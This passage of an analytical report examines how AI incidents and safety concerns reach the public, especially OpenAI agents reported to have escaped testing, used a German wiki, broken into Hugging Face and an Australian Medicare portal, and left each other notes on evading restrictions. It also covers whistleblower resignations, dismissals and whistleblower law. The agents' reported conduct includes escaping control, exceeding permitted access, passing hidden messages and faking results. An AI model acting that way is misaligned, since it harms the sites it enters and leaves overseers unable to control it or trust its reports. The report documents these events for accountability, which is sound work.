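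The researchers found all this in late August and shared it with Reuters before publishing. They had good evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half had chosen names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and the researchers inferred from the visits and the sudden stop that OpenAI staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. The researchers also published the posts, so anyone could check their work.

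Nightingale had no competing product, but its researchers were not entirely neutral. Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast about the dangers of advanced AI, and the discovery supported his warnings. Von Arx wrote that she doubted the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. Publicity in June might have led OpenAI to watch its other agents more closely. But OpenAI found an administrator-level break-in on 5 July and still resumed testing two days later, so knowing about the wiki might not have prevented the attack.

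### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

On 4 September Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned about the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents were doing, but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

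OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the August report. The quoted denial covers only the lawyers, not the claim that officials had known for weeks, which the June visits to the wiki support. Neither side has yet produced a document to back its account of what the lawyers said.

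*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), a later Fortune article, made the allegation sound stronger. It described Reuters' sources as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to stay silent. Reuters had not said where its sources worked, and had described resistance to a wider investigation rather than pressure to keep quiet. If the sources were current employees, they risked their jobs by talking, which would make them more believable. But because they are anonymous, readers can't tell whether they had a quarrel with colleagues or an interest in a competing company.

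It is also unclear when OpenAI's leaders found out. The visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew in June, more than ten weeks before the Reuters article, while Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for "weeks". Engineers may have stopped the agents in June without telling senior managers, who learned about it during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September but did not say when it had found out.

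By then OpenAI had passed up a chance to tell Congress. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI replied on 31 August and mentioned earlier activity in May and June only in a footnote. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September to complain that OpenAI had neither described nor counted these events. Two days later Reuters published its report on one of them.

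Mowshowitz called this a cover-up. Willison thought a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was on public websites. But the posts had been public for three months before anyone outside OpenAI is known to have recognised them, so OpenAI could reasonably have expected them to go unnoticed.

### What the hosting companies did

Nightingale used the wiki's public server logs, not information from Microsoft, to trace about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits on the wiki to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Reuters' article contains no comment from Microsoft, and neither Casar's letter nor a later one from Senator Richard Blumenthal mentions a warning from the company. There is therefore no public sign that Microsoft reported the activity, though it may have spoken to OpenAI privately.

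Nobody has shown that Microsoft knew about the wiki edits, and it may not have noticed them. Even in the busiest week, the agents made only about 1,900 edits a day, which is very little traffic for a large cloud service, and cloud companies do not normally read what their customers send. Microsoft had more chance to notice the July attacks. According to Willison's timeline, agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems obtained credentials for Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and encryption keys. OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring tool had caught that activity. Microsoft had also kept quiet about the India test, but that was Microsoft's own test.

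One agent had taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used it in the attack on Hugging Face. Modal did comment, and OpenAI's report quotes its assurance that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". This was useful to Modal's customers, but it is also what a cloud company would want to publicise. The agents stored files and stolen credentials through a user's account at a third company, which OpenAI called only "Organization 1". That company had no obvious reason to come forward, since OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to its systems.

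JFrog knew about part of the problem ten days before Hugging Face's announcement, because OpenAI had reported the software flaw to it. It is unclear whether JFrog knew at the time that AI agents had found the flaw. JFrog would probably have stayed quiet either way, because companies usually wait until a flaw is fixed before disclosing it.

### More sites, and the reaction of legislators

Reuters' report prompted a wider search. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described activity on a high-school chemistry wiki and simple text-sharing sites. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had also used other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI website. By 10 September, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had counted at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek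 on the open web* (2026). Much of this was unconfirmed, and the volunteers had not traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for health statistics and accessed non-public files. This happened on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident, and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The Australian government then took about two weeks to tell the public.

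On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation. It reported finding attempted edits to Wikipedia and a failed attempt to compromise a note-taking tool, and linked both to OpenAI's agents (Greig, 2026). Like Hugging Face, Wikimedia could search its own records without OpenAI's cooperation.

US legislators had started asking questions before the wiki story. On 3 August the Republican and the Democrat who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). The next day state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing press reports that drew partly on unnamed insiders. One report described an agent leaving notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions.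 OpenAI staff partly confirmed that report on 5 August, when they told a security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Another report, that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, was still unanswered when Casar wrote in September.

After the wiki story, Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. He quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Representative Pat Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November.

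The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had told regulators before Reuters published. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU's reporting deadlines fitted such an incident poorly. Benton reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that two members of the European Parliament who follow AI wanted the Commission to use its powers. One of them, Brando Benifei, called for independent tests and access to models instead of reliance on companies' own reports. OpenAI promised that within weeks it would have a framework for disclosing similar incidents.

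### Why no competitor got there first

Competing AI companies did not bring out any of the main facts. The delays in the table are approximate.

| Fact | Who made it public | Delay | Commercial rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days after the attack ended | Partly, but it did not know whose agent it was |
| The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI, 21 July | 8 days after the attack ended | No |
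| Agents had used the German wiki | Nightingale and Reuters, 4 September | Just over 3 months after the posts began | No |
| OpenAI already knew about the wiki | Unnamed people, through Reuters, 4 September | At least 10 weeks, if staff knew in June | Unknown |
| An agent had entered an Australian health portal | The Australian government, late September | About 3 months | No |
| Agents had tried to misuse Wikimedia's services | Wikimedia, 5 October | Several months | No |

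The victims and Nightingale's researchers supplied most of the evidence that others could check. The unnamed insiders said that officials at OpenAI knew about the wiki and disagreed about how far to investigate, which outsiders could not easily have found out. Their account reached the public only after Nightingale had found the posts.

OpenAI announced the break-in but not the wiki, which suggests that it was quicker to disclose what another company already knew. The break-in was also much more serious, which could by itself explain the difference. The Australian case is harder to excuse this way, because OpenAI knew for almost a month that its agent had entered a government system before it told the government.

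Competitors had no access to Hugging Face's logs, so they could hardly have exposed the July attack. But the wiki's pages were open to everyone, and a small group found them with an AI model and some persistence. Google or Anthropic could easily have run the same search, but neither is known to have done so.

Other developers may not have thought to look for OpenAI's agents on the open web, or may have had too much to lose, since they might have found their own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. Rep. Casar had sent Anthropic a similar letter in August about its own security lapses. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026),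 from his office, he complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted limits.

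## Staff who resign and speak publicly

Reuters' sources on the German wiki stayed anonymous, but other insiders resign and speak under their own names. Since 2024 many have left AI companies this way, most visibly OpenAI. They have told the public more about their fears and their former employers' attitudes than about particular events, partly because of the contracts they signed.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

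Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing the non-disparagement agreement that the company gave to departing staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps AI insiders find lawyers, says he risked vested shares worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put their value at $1.7 million. He described his decision on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and Vox reported on the contracts in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then backed away from the threat to take back former employees' shares, and the company said it was removing some of the harsher terms.

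AIWI, citing a LessWrong post, says that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life and that only five had publicly confirmed being released from them. Five is a minimum, because OpenAI may have released others who never said so.

This disclosure was effective. Anyone with a copy of the contract could check the claim, the information was new to the public, and the company changed its practice. The disclosure also helped explain why outsiders had heard so little from former staff, though it revealed nothing about the danger of any model.

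The reversal left in place the confidentiality agreements that staff sign when they join. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but still could not safely publish a test report as proof.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half gave their names, including Neel Nanda, who was still at DeepMind. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the signatories asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied by pointing to two existing channels that would keep a complaint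 inside the company, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included members of its board.

Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details. It found only one specific allegation in Kokotajlo's interview with The New York Times, about Microsoft's test in India, and wrote that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions. It also gave the obvious reply that the signatories' contracts prevented them from saying more.

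That reply is plausible, but nobody outside the companies could test it, because an employee with no damning evidence could also say that a contract prevents them from giving details. The best evidence in the signatories' favour is that the one allegation Kokotajlo did make turned out to be true.

In July, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's staff agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the government pays for useful tips. If so, the agreements were a bigger obstacle to oversight than a ban on criticism, because they could have stopped staff from speaking even to officials who would have kept the information secret. The SEC could check the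 allegation by reading the agreements, but it investigates in private, so the public may not learn for years whether it acted on a complaint like this.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. In a thread on X that drew more than 115 million views, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself.

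The thread contains very little that anyone could check. Its closest approach to a factual claim is that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, partly supported this. He wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", although he put the chance at under 10% over the next decade. He later added that, according to Anthropic's risk report, present-day AI was unlikely to gain that kind of power.

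Coxon's most useful factual statement came the next day and favoured his former employer. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. When he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", he therefore seems to have meant that they should not be in the race at all. Someone who read only the thread could easily have thought he had witnessed misconduct.

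Coxon gave more detail on 5 October, when he testified to the New York City Council. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, and he appeared at her request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026) reported that Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared by video under subpoena.

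The three men made several claims that the Council could follow up.

- Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Anthropic confirmed the first part for itself in a securities filing that month, which put Claude's share of its code contributions in September at over 90%. The second part matters more for safety, and a company's records of code reviews would help to settle it.
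- Turner said he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. Google signed, he said, while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. The document and the date of signature could confirm this, but Turner had already published the story in July.
- Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to find out about the Hugging Face attack. This is true, but he had left OpenAI two years earlier and the timeline was public. On recent events he is now a well-informed commentator rather than an insider.

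Coxon also said that companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody gave them (AFP, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack is decent evidence for that claim.

The forecasts got more attention. Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its present course, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, had just put the chance of human extinction at around 50%. These estimates describe somewhat different events, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) remarked that nobody can test them. They still have some value, because people who work with the most capable models may notice trends before others do. But Hubinger worked at the same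 company as Coxon and was far less pessimistic, so their disagreement probably reflects judgement more than anything only one of them knew.

Menin also asked the companies' representatives to put a number on the chance of catastrophe. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But a number would not have helped the Council much. If the Council had asked how much AI-written code a human reviews, somebody could at least have checked the answer.

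KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, written by CNN reporters, notes that Coxon's warning was not new. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to regulate AI and slow its development. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist had warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. Within days of the resignation, Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed that development should slow down. Coxon may have hastened this, but he had written that the Hugging Face attack had already made agreements between American developers more realistic.

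### David Robinson

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company. He had led the team that explained OpenAI's models and their risks to the public, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he was well placed to know what those reports left out.

Most of what the press quoted from his essay was about culture. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that its staff were capable people who tried to make good choices, but that the company could not take enough care while it rushed from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. His main factual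 example, OpenAI's failure to control its agents during testing, was already well known. The press accounts mention no safety report that misled the public and no launch that went ahead against his team's advice.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. That same week it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation suggests the company could stop a launch when a test went badly, but it doesn't refute Robinson, whose complaint covered several years of work.

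In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall judged Robinson a fairly reliable narrator. Robinson is not a programmer and did not come from the circles in which belief in AI catastrophe is common. He joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the pessimists, and left unable to rule out that the pessimists were right. A sceptic who changes his mind is more persuasive than someone who arrived worried. But Marshall also noted that it is hard to work at any company for three years without absorbing its assumptions. Evidence, his colleagues, or both may have changed Robinson's mind.

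The table sorts the main public statements of the three former employees.

| Speaker | Checkable facts | Judgements about culture | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 and 2026 | The exit contract; the India test; OpenAI's delay in noticing the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI | Today's safety fixes may fail later |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI writes most of the code and staff check it less carefully; he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI |
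| Robinson, 2026 | OpenAI failed to control its agents during testing | OpenAI moves too fast between launches to take enough care | Failures will do more harm as AI becomes more capable |

Only two disclosures, the exit contract and the India test, were new to the public and later confirmed. Both came from Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his family's wealth to be free to speak.

### AIWI's collection of cases

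Famous resignations are a small and unusual sample. In March 2026 AIWI published a broader collection of 6 named and 16 anonymous cases. It searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and selected those that concerned AI safety or the leading AI developers. AIWI worked from public sources such as news reports and congressional records. It invited the whistleblowers to review their entries, though not all replied, and it did not contact the companies. The collection is a useful catalogue of allegations, but AIWI did not independently verify them.

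Besides Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the letter, the named cases include people from outside the newest AI companies, such as Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. AIWI found that most of the named people complained internally first and went outside the company when that failed. Its newsletter implies that all six did so, but its case list shows an internal complaint for only four. The exceptions are Kokotajlo and Haugen, the two whom AIWI credits with influencing legislation.

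That credit is also doubtful. AIWI lists Kokotajlo's case on its website as a significant influence on SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, but says in its newsletter that the direct link is "unknown". It also says Haugen's testimony shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the UK government published a draft of the Online Safety Act in May 2021. Haugen only went public in autumn 2021, though she may well have strengthened the final texts.

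AIWI also reports that every named case had some effect on the company. This is less impressive than it sounds, because "effect" includes public scrutiny, and AIWI can find a case only if it has attracted public attention. The collection would miss a complaint that a manager ignored and no journalist heard about. It would also miss people who saw a safety problem and said nothing, so the 22 cases don't show how many people kept quiet.

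The anonymous cases are more informative about safety than most of the public resignations. Journalists reported all 16 between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said that Grok had produced sexual images of children when users asked for them. AIWI adds that xAI sent no reports of such material in 2024 to the US centre that collects them.

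Confidentiality agreements probably explain much of this difference, since anonymous sources can more easily risk breaking them. But anonymity may be getting harder to keep. Another case in the collection describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and identify who had seen the information.

OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. Those companies may have been less careful, or their staff may only have been unhappier or known more journalists.

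### New employers and old shares

Many people who leave an AI company over safety go on to work for another one. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Murati's Thinking Machines six months later. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines. These moves make sense for people who want to continue their research, because few other employers can offer the computers they need. But a former employee's criticism is easier to trust if it came before the rival's job offer, and outsiders rarely know whether it did.

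Shares in a rival can also give former staff a financial reason to criticise a developer. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That answers the common suspicion that AI researchers talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so in theory he could gain from Anthropic's losses. This probably didn't motivate him, since he criticised OpenAI just as harshly and suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, which would hurt both companies.

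By leaving Anthropic early, he gave up shares that longer-serving colleagues would have kept, which is good evidence that he was sincere. But leaving early also limits his credibility, because he had only four months to see how the company behaved.

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI. Public alarm brings attention to its work, which gives him some reason to favour the more frightening interpretation of an ambiguous event. He has no product to sell, though, and this incentive is much weaker than a stake in a rival developer.

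### What a resignation shows by itself

Resigning from a well-paid job is the kind of visible, costly step that Lupia and McCubbins thought informative, but people resign for many reasons, and none of the following departures was evidence that a model had failed a safety test. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, Tech Brew (2026) reported, and two co-founders of xAI left in the same week with friendly farewells. The following month Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon. In a statement carried by Michigan Public (2026), she said that surveillance and autonomous weapons had "deserved more deliberation than they got", but expressed deep respect for Altman and his team.

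A rough calculation shows that a single departure is weak evidence of a hidden safety problem. Suppose that 15% of a company's safety researchers leave in an ordinary year, that 30% leave in a year when it is hiding a serious problem, and that it hides one in one year out of ten. If outsiders know only that one particular researcher has left, the chance of a hidden problem rises from 10% to about 18%. If 14 out of 30 leave, which is roughly what Kokotajlo described at OpenAI in 2024, the same method gives about 99%.

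The second figure is far too high because it assumes that each person decided independently. Colleagues often leave together, for instance when a company closes their team, a respected manager goes, or a rival recruits several of them. If all 14 left for one shared reason, their departures provide little more evidence than a single resignation would. The right figure for OpenAI in 2024 is probably somewhere in between. Jan Leike, one of the most senior people to go, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune (2024)), which suggests a long dispute rather than a sudden discovery.

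Public resignations have also become less informative as they have become more common. Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, and Robinson acknowledged that publicly quitting an AI company had become something of a cliché. Outsiders now learn more from what departing employees can document than from the resignation itself.

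Staying is even harder to interpret than resigning. An employee may stay because the company is careful, because their shares have not vested, or because they think they can do more good from inside. Hubinger publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, so a regulator who counted only resignations would have missed his agreement.

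## Three dismissed OpenAI researchers and the law on who may speak

A few weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs, which for two of them included talking to outside safety groups. Very little of the evidence is public, and US whistleblower law would probably not protect those conversations even if the researchers' account is entirely accurate.

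### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It gave no examples and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face break-in, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members*.

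Each of the three describes a different reason.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the break-in. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that OpenAI said it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he was told this only verbally.

Balesni also worked on the break-in and was trying to get several AI companies to promise to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or software can check it for dangerous plans, but some new designs could make this harder. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details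 from documents before sharing them.

Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to do so for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove the access, but it didn't. Messages to her and to the executive arrived in the same inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. She later warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Korbak's and Balesni's accounts support that warning much better than hers does.

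In the letter, the three also respond to two rumours. They deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own work on the subject. Colleagues had also heard that somebody shared a memo meant for the board. The three believe this rumour is based on a mistaken assumption and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

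### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be true. He may have given METR something that OpenAI had not cleared, which the company could consider mishandling information even if he saw it as part of his job. The dispute would then depend on what the rules said at the time. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Korbak and colleagues say that the policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". A dated copy of the policy would help a lot to settle this, but neither side has published one. The letter's careful wording also leaves room for an accidental breach. It says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the rules and that none of the three believes they exceeded their jobs.

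Nobody has said publicly which documents or messages OpenAI objected to, whether METR received anything it should not have, or whether the company warned anyone first. OpenAI may have decent reasons for this, since accusing a named person of specific misconduct risks a defamation claim and describing a secret reveals part of it. But without an example, outsiders can't tell whether there was a serious breach or only a pretext. METR has its own copies of what Korbak sent and could help them judge, if its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

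The same difficulty arose in January, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would find it almost as hard to prove publicly that hers was not.

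Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight. No lawsuit, official inquiry or settlement over the dismissals is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, because settlements are usually confidential and agencies often investigate in private. California also generally allows three years to sue for retaliation.

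### The White House accord

Two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI promised to let outsiders check its controls. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the two-page document calls for developers to adopt.

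- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

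The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

An outside evaluator needs employees to tell it which records exist, what a log entry means and which tests the company skipped. None of the four layers covers what employees may tell the evaluator, or protects them if the company later decides they said too much.

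*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three whistleblower advocates, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. For now, only the researchers' own accounts support the claim that they were dismissed for sharing information. OpenAI could also keep its promise to METR and still dismiss an employee who used the wrong channel. But employees who don't know what is permitted will probably tell an evaluator less than the company would have allowed, and the evaluator may never notice.

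### California's two laws

Employers in California can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. The three researchers would therefore have to show that OpenAI punished them for doing something a statute protects.

The most important statute is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a suspected breach of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause for the suspicion, but doesn't have to be right. The section also applies when the employer only believes that the employee has reported or may report a breach.

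Once employees who sue under this section show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. To prove that in court, OpenAI would have to produce the kind of detail that it has kept from the public. But the employer has this burden only if there was a protected report. The researchers' letter describes disagreements, safety research and authorised work with outsiders, but no protected report. METR is neither a government agency nor a manager at OpenAI, so telling METR about something, even a crime, is not a protected report.

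Requiring a suspected breach of law leaves a serious gap in whistleblower protection. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. When they wrote, it was very uncertain whether any of this was illegal, so an employee who reported it to the government might have had no protection.

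California partly filled the gap with SB 53, its law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The danger must also be on the law's list, which includes help with biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI gave the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. An employee who reported that model would probably have no protection under SB 53, even if it put many people at risk.

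The law also protects few people, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni would probably qualify. So might Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have qualified. An early draft included contractors, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

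SB 53 may help other employees indirectly. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical incidents to the state, and not to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules now violates state law, so section 1102.5 should protect any California employee who reports it to the government, including one outside SB 53's narrow group. If the company in Bullock and Arnold's example lied about a catastrophic risk today, an employee would have a much better claim.

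But this gives companies a reason to promise less. A vague framework is hard to violate, so employees have little to report. In comments on a draft report by California's AI policy working group, Bullock and Arnold (2025) similarly argued that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strict ones. They argued that legal protection should depend on how serious and how likely the danger is.

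### The SEC rule and the federal bill

A federal rule, the SEC's Rule 21F-17, already overrides confidentiality agreements that would stop someone from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. It bars any person or company from impeding such a report, including by threatening to enforce the agreement. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's staff contracts was based on this rule. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and it protects individuals in general, including contractors and shareholders. But its purpose is to protect investors, so it covers a report about a dangerous model only if the company may have misled investors about it.

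No federal statute protects AI company staff who warn of a danger when no law has been broken. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect them. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and of security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or criminals steal a model. Current and former employees could report to government officials or inside the company, and no contract could waive their rights.

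Sayidali and colleagues apply this standard to the Hugging Face break-in. If an employee had seen beforehand that a model under test might get out, and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected them. SB 53 would protect only someone in a job it covers who reasonably expected damage on the enormous scale it specifies, which the break-in did not cause. The federal bill would require a serious danger, but not a catastrophe.

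Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill. Because Congress passes a defence bill every year, this was the protections' best chance so far of becoming law. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained protections for whistleblowers.

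Congress could also take protection away. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would override them too. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, but SB 53 might not. If Congress overrode SB 53, employees would lose its protection for warnings about catastrophic risks and could no longer use section 1102.5 to report breaches of the duties it imposes.

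### New York and the European Union

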